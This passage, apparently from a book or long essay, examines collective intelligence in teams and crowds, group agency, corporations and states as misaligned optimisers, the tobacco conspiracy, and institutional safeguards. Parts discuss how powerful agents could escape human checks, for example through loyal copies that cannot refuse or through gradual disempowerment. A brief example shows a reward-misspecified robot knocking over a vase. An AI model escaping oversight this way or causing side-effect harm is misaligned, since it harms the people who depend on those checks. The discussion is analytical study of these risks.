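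Animals also raise the question of whose welfare counts. Pearce asks whether people should want a superintelligence that is friendly to humans or one that is friendly to every being that can feel, and suspects that the first would make human bias permanent. The two could conflict badly. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and an enhanced pig that cared about the welfare of others might try to stop them by force. Its designers would probably call this a failure of alignment, but they would have to justify that view, because the definition of benevolence used here refers to the welfare of others without naming a species.

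## How much smarter teams and crowds are than their members

A group can become more capable without anyone altering a brain. People have worked in teams, courts and markets for thousands of years, so we have far more evidence about this route than about emulations or enhanced apes. A group's ability is a separate question from whether it has goals of its own, and is much easier to measure.

### Kasparov against the World

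In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. After each of Kasparov's moves, the World Team had 24 hours to vote on a reply, and it played the most popular move. Four young experts, aged 14 to 19, publicly recommended moves.

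The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier World Team. Kasparov also won, but he needed 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, asks how the team could play so far above the average level of its members, some of whom hardly knew the rules. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

Crowds can choose well partly because bad votes are spread across many options. A commenter on Nielsen's article points out that a chess position offers roughly 30 moves. If 2,500 voters choose at random, each move gets about 83 votes. If another 2,500 divide equally between two sensible moves, each of those gets 1,250 more, so the random voters almost never decide the result.

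Scattering explains how the team avoided blunders, but not how it found good moves. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes a core of 10 to 20 regular analysts who met on the game's bulletin board. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion and one of the four advisers, sorted through their ideas, wrote to grandmasters and published a tree of possible moves with the best replies to each. On move 10 she suggested a queen move that led to unfamiliar positions. From then until move 50, the World played every move she recommended.

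Nielsen concludes that large groups can solve creative problems far too hard for any one member. Some of his commenters reply that Kasparov was really playing Krush and a few grandmasters, and that having a day per move cancelled much of his advantage in calculating at the board. One game can't settle this, but the commenters seem closer to the truth. Over 90% of the voters saw only the advisers' recommendations, so the game mostly shows what twenty well-organised people can do when thousands agree to follow them.

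The team began to lose when its members started making the same mistakes. At move 52, Krush and the bulletin board wanted one king move, but two other advisers both recommended a weaker one, which narrowly won the vote. At move 51, a poor pawn advance had won, and some people claimed to have rigged the vote. Microsoft said this was impossible, until a team member named Martin Sims cast 5% of the votes for a move by himself. The team made its decisive error at move 54 with another pawn advance, which gave Kasparov a forced win, though in theory it could have taken him until move 137. At move 58, a failed email delayed Krush's recommendation, and voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. Her move would also have lost, but more slowly, according to a later computer analysis described in *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*.

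### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained in 1785 why a majority can be wiser than its members. Suppose n people, an odd number, vote on a question with two possible answers. If each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

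where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is above one half, P rises towards certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, about 61 will usually be right. The majority fails only if that number drops to 50 or below, which happens about 2% of the time, so the group is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority wrong 98% of the time.

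The weak assumption is that voters' judgments are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that a secret ballot does not guarantee this, because voters who never speak to each other may have heard the same lying witness. Suppose the evidence everyone relies on is sound in 75% of cases and misleading otherwise. If each voter is right 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% when it is misleading, each is still right 60% of the time on average.

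| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 75% |

When members of a crowd all have the same evidence, a crowd of any size is right only as often as that evidence is sound. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that people in courtrooms and on many expert panels normally share evidence in this way. The problem would be worse for a committee of identical emulations, because its members would share habits of reasoning as well as evidence.

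### Forecasting teams

People who discuss a question can do better than people who only vote on it, because they can combine what they know. Suppose three forecasters each give an event a 50% chance, and then each privately learns a different, independent fact that doubles the odds. All three will say 67%, and so will their average. If they share their facts, the odds double three times, to 8 to 1, and the right forecast is 89%. But if all three had learned the same fact, the right forecast would still be 67%. A team therefore has to find out whether its members know the same facts or different ones before it can tell how confident to be.

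The Good Judgment Project compared teams with individuals in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as wars and election results, some alone and others in randomly assigned online teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and Dan Gardner report that the teams were 23% more accurate than the individuals in the first year.

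The project then put its best forecasters, about the top 2%, into teams. These teams beat prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, by 15% to 30%. Much of this advantage came from choosing good members, but those members also became about 50% more accurate on average after they joined, though practice may explain some of that improvement. The random assignment in the first year is better evidence, and it suggests a gain that would be useful to governments, although people were still making ordinary human forecasts.

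### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general intelligence factor. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. The study tested 699 people in 192 groups of two to five on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources.

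Groups that were good at one task tended to be good at others. A single factor explained 43% of the variance in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, about as much as the general factor explains in tests of individuals. In the first study, a group's score on this factor predicted how well it played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

The surprising result was how little the members' own intelligence seemed to matter.

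| Feature of the group | Correlation with the group factor |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Members' average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.26 |
| Uneven speaking, with a few people doing most of the talking | −0.41 |

The women scored higher than the men on the test of reading emotions, and this accounted for most of the link between a group's intelligence and its share of women. Woolley and colleagues suggested that it should be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than a person's, for example with better tools for working together. If so, a group could enhance itself cheaply, without waiting for advances in genetics or surgery.

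Other researchers doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation in scores on many tasks. They also found signs that some groups had made little effort. Such groups do badly on every task, so scores on different tasks rise and fall together even without a general ability. Woolley and two colleagues defended the factor in a 2018 reply.

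Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that groups differ in general ability, but in three studies with 312 people they found that the members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. The share of women did not matter. If they are right, making a group smarter mostly means recruiting or producing smarter people, so the group route to superintelligence depends on the routes that enhance individuals.

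Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least partly. In the samples they could combine, the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task, compared with 0.06 for members' average IQ. This is weaker support for Woolley than it looks, because her team had supplied nearly all the data for the 0.26 figure and about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. Older reviews had put the correlation between group performance and members' average IQ at 0.28.

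The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), came out the same year. It combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How members worked together was the best predictor of this factor, about twice as good as their individual skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent check. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a later analysis of data on the same number of people and groups, divides collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning.

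The evidence for advice about how to compose a group is weaker than the evidence for the factor itself. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues, found no significant link between group intelligence and turn-taking, skill at reading emotions or the share of women, though conscientious members did seem to help. Some small groups are probably better than others at a range of short, well-defined tasks, and both clever members and good cooperation probably contribute. None of these studies shows that a group can be vastly more intelligent than the people in it.

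### What limits a group

Communication becomes harder as a group grows. Five people form 10 pairs, 50 people form 1,225, and 5,000 people form about 12.5 million. A coordinator like Krush removes the need for every pair to talk, but one person then has to take in everything. If each of 5,000 voters had written her 100 words about a move, reading them at 250 words a minute would have taken 33 hours, and the team had 24 hours to reply.

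Some work also cannot be divided. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence in one head, n people can finish it faster than one person by a factor of at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of a task can't be divided among people, a hundred people are about nine times as fast as one, and a million are still less than ten times as fast. Other tasks depend on the weakest member. Climbers on one rope move at the pace of the slowest, so adding people can slow them down but not speed them up.

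Mathematicians have tested how far a problem can be divided among many people. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project by inviting readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a known theorem about unavoidable patterns in high-dimensional grids. Gowers and Nielsen reported in *Nature* that year that 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments in 37 days and essentially solved the main problem.

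A later Polymath project shows more clearly that groups are good at refining a method once it exists. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. A Polymath group improved different parts of the proof and within months had reduced the gap to 4,680. The idea that changed the method came from individuals. James Maynard, working alone, found a different method that reduced the gap to 600, and Terence Tao had the same idea independently at about the same time. The group then adopted the new method and reduced the gap to 246.

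The hardest limit for a group to escape is what its members can understand. If none of them can grasp an idea, adding more people of the same kind does not help. Larger groups do better when some people can solve a problem and the others recognise the right answer when they hear it. If one person in ten can solve a puzzle, for example, a group of 20 has an 88% chance of including someone who can. Relying on the best member works well for mathematical proofs, which are much easier to check than to find, but badly for plans whose merits are hard to judge, because the person with the best plan may be outvoted.

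Groups can partly get round this limit by dividing what they need to know. No one understands every component of an airliner, but each component is understood by someone, and other people understand how the components fit together. The aircraft can therefore be more complicated than anything one person could design, although each component still has to be simple enough for some engineer to understand.

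### Whether humanity is already a superintelligence

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks that the internet is joining people and machines into a "global brain". In the abstract of a 2013 paper reproduced in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, he predicts that an intelligence explosion will spread across all people and devices instead of happening in a single AI system. No person, organisation or machine would control the result, according to his history of the idea, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because these can do things that no person can do alone.

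Weyl is right that groups can be smarter than their members, but a superintelligence would have to far outdo the best people in nearly every field. Humanity's abilities are superhuman in breadth, because people together know far more than any one person and can build things that nobody could build alone. For most single problems, though, those abilities are not superhuman in depth. Tens of thousands of people with expert advisers and computers could not beat one man at chess, although he had advisers and computers too, and good forecasting teams beat individuals by tens of per cent. Groups are also slow, and they often have to wait for one person to have the crucial idea.

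A collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to vastly outperform anything that exists today, so humanity could become one only by getting much better organised. Faster connections alone probably won't achieve this, because they don't give people more time to read or help them understand what they read.

Connections can also make errors less independent. If 101 voters ask the same chatbot and follow its advice, they have in effect cast one vote. Schneider (2024) argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain, and warns that AI services from separate companies might organise themselves into larger systems that nobody understands. Methods for aligning a single AI might not work on such a system. Weyl worries that social media rewards divisive voices and so weakens people's shared knowledge. As a partial remedy, he recommends Polis, a tool used in Taiwan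 that shows people where groups with opposing opinions agree.

Heylighen expects the global brain to pursue the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Pooling knowledge better could help it achieve that goal, but would not cause it to adopt the goal.

### Better pooling in good and bad hands

Pooling judgments well reduces one of the dangers of powerful agents, that nobody corrects their mistakes. A ministry that asks independent experts before it acts will do less accidental harm than a minister who asks nobody. But Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. Counting more votes will not correct a majority that wants to rob a minority, because that desire is not a factual mistake.

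The theorem applies equally to people with bad aims. If 101 plotters each have a 60% chance of picking the more effective of two plans, their majority will pick it 98% of the time. Woolley's factor also measures how well a group performs a task, not whether it should. One of the tasks used to measure it was moral reasoning, but a group that answers moral questions well in a laboratory can still ignore those answers afterwards.

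The need for secrecy limits how much most plotters can use these methods. Kasparov could read nearly everything the World Team wrote, and a terrorist cell that asked 5,000 strangers for advice would soon attract the police. Open collaboration therefore helps honest groups more than secret ones, though it also lets in saboteurs, as the vote-rigging showed. But a government that does not need to hide its aims can consult as many experts as it likes, and could use the best forecasting methods to plan a war of conquest.

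The people who carry out a harmful plan can also refuse. If each person who knows about it has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 23% with five people and 92% with 50. This protection, like the wisdom of a crowd, depends on the members' independence. If a leader chose 50 people for their loyalty, or used 50 copies of one emulation, the chance of exposure could fall towards 5% or lower.

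## Companies and states as agents with goals of their own

Good forecasting makes a group better at pursuing any aim, so the safety of the group route depends on where a group's aims come from. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that they often do not come from the group's members. He developed this view with the philosopher Christian List, starting from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

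Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The defendant is liable only if their carelessness caused the injury and they had a duty of care towards the injured person.

| Judge | Did carelessness cause the injury? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
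| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant goes free if the court votes on the verdict, but has to pay if the court votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them. Pettit calls this choice the discursive dilemma. A group cannot be sure of both following its members' views on every question and being consistent.

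The problem is common in large groups. If 60% of members accept each of the two premises, and their opinions on them are unrelated, only 36% accept both. Majorities will then almost always accept the premises and reject the conclusion. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements if it allows members to hold any consistent opinions, counts everyone equally, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

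A group with a purpose usually cannot tolerate inconsistency in its decisions, though some other groups can. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September its members might vote to spend more on everything else, and the party would be ridiculed. It therefore has to let earlier decisions settle many later ones, even when most members now disagree. This gives it some goal stability, which the earlier theory assumed and most committees seemed to lack.

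The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that saying a group believes something is only a figurative way of saying that most of its members do. Pettit answers with the example of a company owned by three workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but two of the three accept each condition. If the company decides by majority vote on each condition, it accepts a sacrifice that every owner rejects, which no summary of the owners' opinions could explain.

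### Good members and harmful decisions

Decent people can do harm in the same way. Suppose a company's rule is to sell a new pesticide if the tests were adequate, farmers will follow the instructions, and the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Each of three directors doubts a different condition, so each, deciding alone, would keep the pesticide off the market. But if the board votes on each condition separately, every condition passes two to one and the company sells the pesticide.

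If three directors were in a room together, one of them would probably notice and reopen the question. In a large company, engineers may settle one condition this year and lawyers another the next, without anyone ever considering the whole decision. A final vote on the act itself, with refusal as the default, would be a fairly easy protection. The company would sometimes contradict its own premises, but only by declining to act.

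This matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to put kind, enhanced people in a well-designed institution. Kind members would help, but designing the institution is a separate problem that higher intelligence would not remove. The problem in the table would arise even if all the judges were geniuses. A good constitution can also hold selfish members to commitments that better people made before them.

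### Group agents compared with machines

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes a group agent as an AI system that runs on social hardware. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Companies, courts and states can meet this definition, but the pedestrians on a street, as a group, do not. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

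Groups have one safety advantage over machines. A group can act only if some of its members do, and they can refuse, whereas a machine may not need anyone's cooperation once it is running.

Groups and machines can both cause harm for which nobody seems fully responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held no one responsible in proportion to that carelessness. List would hold the company itself responsible. He would also let powerful organisations operate only if they can make moral judgements about their choices, get the information they need to make those judgements and control what they do. They might also need insurance or enough money to pay for the harm they cause.

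He proposes a similar rule for AI systems in high-stakes work, unless a legal representative accepts full responsibility for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. A company can meet the requirement more easily, because it can appoint an ethics committee of people who already understand morality. But whether the company follows their advice depends on its incentives.

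### Whether companies are already misaligned superintelligences

In a talk to a hackers' congress, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) called companies "very old, very slow AIs" and argued that they have the wrong goals. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that converts everything it can reach into paperclips. Whatever companies make, they all pursue revenue because they need it to survive.

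Stross thinks regulators are the main protection but fail in two ways. Industries capture them, because the people who understand a complicated technology mostly work for the firms that sell it. They also act late, as when the European Union's rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, after other methods of tracking people had become widespread. The writer Ted Chiang, whom Boucher quotes, thinks that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a monstrous AI, they are really describing unchecked capitalism.

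Stross's example of the car industry is weaker than it sounds, because the industry mostly gives customers what they want and so is only partly misaligned. He counts about 1.25 million road deaths a year as a side effect of selling cars, but he also credits regulation with making cars much safer.

Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts that companies and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers, but warns against taking the comparison too far. Like any group, a company can't use an idea that none of its members can grasp. It also can't redesign itself quickly, because its parts are people who need training and may object. Productivity that grows 2% a year takes 35 years to double, which gives rivals and courts time to respond. Yudkowsky has likewise argued that companies lack most of the abilities that would make one mistake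 in their goals fatal to everybody. Stross's own figures support this reply. A superintelligence that wanted to survive would presumably outlast most companies, and he reports that a typical company in the main American share index now lasts fewer than 20 years, down from 60.

States are more dangerous than companies because they have armies. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in 2016 that he found the prospect of nasty AI systems no scarier than the nasty governments that already exist. That offers little reassurance, since governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century even though they needed human beings to carry out every order. A commenter on his article thought such governments were less dangerous than a superhuman AI because they suppress information, which tends to make them less intelligent than other governments.

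### The tobacco companies

American cigarette companies did enormous harm without being cleverer than the people who opposed them. The main account is federal judge Gladys Kessler's (2006) judgment in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*. She found that by 1953 the companies saw a need to act together against the growing evidence that smoking causes disease, and that they then began a joint campaign to deny the link, although they acknowledged it in internal documents.

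People at several levels of the tobacco industry knew about the risks of smoking. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

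This was therefore not a discursive dilemma, in which a group reaches a conclusion that its members reject. Senior people knew the truth, and their companies said the opposite because each had strong reasons to keep quiet:

- Addicted customers kept buying, and the companies needed what they called "replacement smokers" for those who quit or died.
- If one company admitted the danger, injured smokers could use the admission against all of them. Lawyers therefore helped to choose which research the industry paid for.
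- Employees who produced unwelcome results put their jobs at risk. When Victor DeNoble's laboratory at Philip Morris showed that rats would work for doses of nicotine, the company blocked publication and closed the laboratory in 1984.

Kessler concluded that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted. The government failed to prove one charge, that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less dangerous cigarettes.

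The deception broke down when members and allies defected. In 1994 someone who had worked on Brown & Williamson's documents leaked thousands of pages. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the big companies, settled with many of the states suing the industry and admitted that smoking causes cancer. The others agreed in 1998 to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years and to close the industry's joint research council and lobbying institute. The federal government sued in 1999 and won in 2006.

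The penalty was small by comparison. The government had wanted $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court ruled this out. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that the government then asked for $130 billion for stop-smoking programmes, and later cut its demands to $14.5 billion. Kessler thought the appeals ruling prevented her from granting even that. According to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*, she ordered the companies to pay the government's legal costs, stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar", and publish corrections. She exempted Liggett from these orders.

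Appeals delayed the corrections further. They first appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017, and in shops in 2023, 70 years after the joint campaign began. Tobacco Stops With Me reproduces one of the statements, that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans a day. At that rate, smoking killed about three million Americans between the government's suit and Kessler's judgment. An earlier verdict would have saved only some of them, because most had already smoked for decades.

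People outside the tobacco companies did much to protect the public before any court did. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to 21% in 2006. The companies could delay public understanding, but they couldn't stop independent scientists from finding the truth. A group much cleverer than everyone outside it might have been able to stop them.

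### Teams with a large lead

In 2008 Robin Hanson asked when outsiders should worry about a team that gets far ahead of everyone else. His posts, with Yudkowsky's comments, appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In the first post he imagines UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements secret and plans to emerge once it can take over most industries.

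Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. He never suggested taking over the world and came nowhere near doing so. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. In the post "Friendly Teams", Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

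The next post, "Friendliness Factors", lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads grow when success makes further success easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when competitors buy from or own shares in one another, use common standards, or learn one another's secrets.

Leaks of information can greatly reduce a leading team's advantage. Suppose two teams start out equally capable, and one improves by 20% a round while its rival improves by 10%. After 20 rounds the leader is 5.7 times as capable. If the rival copies enough at the end of each round to halve the gap, the lead settles at about 8%.

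Yudkowsky objected to the word "friendliness". He used it to describe what an agent values and does, so a mind more powerful than all its rivals could still be friendly if it left people alone. Hanson reworded the post, and Yudkowsky then agreed that all the factors mattered and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also expected competitors to share more if they had similar values, could make binding agreements to divide the gains, or did not see themselves as racing for a single prize. Hanson replied that he saw no greater cumulative advantage for AI systems than for human teams with tools.

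Most of Hanson's factors keep a team from gaining a large lead, so outsiders depend less on its goodwill. Once a team has such a lead, few of these factors give it a reason to share. An agreement to divide the gains has to be made earlier, while nobody knows who will win and courts can still enforce it.

### Contracts with gaps

Even a willing team would find it hard to write down everything it owes to others. Economists have long known that no contract can cover every situation, because nobody can foresee them all and some things that matter can't be measured. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare this problem with designing an AI system's rewards.

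Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot whose reward depends on carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path and the reward doesn't cover vases, the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker with the same contract would walk round it, knowing that breaking things is wrong, that the employer would be angry and that a court would read an ordinary duty of care into the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will need something similar to the law and custom that fill the gaps in human contracts.

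They also use a result about jobs that combine several tasks. If an employer pays generously for the tasks that are easy to measure, workers neglect the rest, so weaker incentives can produce better work. A cigarette company can count its sales every week, but the cancers appear decades later and other people pay the medical bills.

Filling the gaps requires someone who understands the unwritten terms and has a reason to respect them. An enhanced person or an accurate emulation would have an advantage over an unfamiliar machine because they would understand those terms from the start. The tobacco executives also understood the terms, but for 40 years they didn't have a sufficient reason to comply.

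### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human labour to function. A government that starves its citizens loses taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over the work, institutions lose this second reason to serve people, even if the AI systems always obey orders.

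The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on changing the law. A state funded by taxes from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and could replace the police and soldiers who might have sided with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to influence their own future, without any sudden seizure of power. Fox and Shulman's point about kindness applies here to institutions, which may stop treating people well once they no longer need them if that need was their reason for doing so.

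Oil-rich countries offer a partial test. Their governments can live on oil money instead of taxing their people, and many are undemocratic. But Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil, and remains one. Retired people in many countries also live well without working, because they own property and vote. Rights can therefore survive long after the need that helped create them. However, Norway still relies on Norwegians to run its courts and army, and nobody has seen what happens when a state needs none of its citizens.

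### Which safeguards depend on slowness

People have had centuries to develop protections against powerful groups, but most of these protections work only while the group is fairly slow or needs human help.

| Safeguard | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Victims sue, and the group pays | Harm that comes too fast, or is too great for anyone to repair |
| Competition | Customers and workers leave for a rival | A lead that grows faster than rivals can copy |
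| Divided powers | One body can block another | Decisions too fast or too complicated for the blocking body to review |
| Dissolution | A court breaks up the group or takes its assets | A group that can hide its assets or defend itself |
| Refusal by members | Employees resign, leak documents or disobey | Machines, or copies of one loyal person, that do the work instead |

Liability deters a company less the later the penalty comes. Suppose a deception earns a company $1 billion now, with a 50% chance of a penalty later, and the company discounts future money at 5% a year. To outweigh the gain, the penalty must exceed about $2.6 billion if it comes after five years and about $23 billion if it comes after 50, by which time the people who made the decision will have retired. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) supports criminal as well as civil liability for organisations, but a company can't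 be imprisoned.

Dissolution is the strongest sanction, and it is easier to justify against a company than against an enhanced person because few people think a company can suffer, although its members can. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, thousands of innocent employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Courts therefore hesitate to dissolve companies. The US government did not sue Standard Oil until 1906, when the company was 36 years old, and did not break it up until 1911. Courts also cannot dissolve a hostile state with a modern army.

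Protections that require permission in advance depend less on speed, because the group has to wait while outsiders investigate. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, did not know that the drug caused birth defects, but she thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. The company could not sell the drug without her approval, so she did not have to outwit it to keep the drug off the market. By the time doctors in Germany and Australia identified the danger in 1961, the drug had harmed thousands of children elsewhere but fewer than 20 in the United States.
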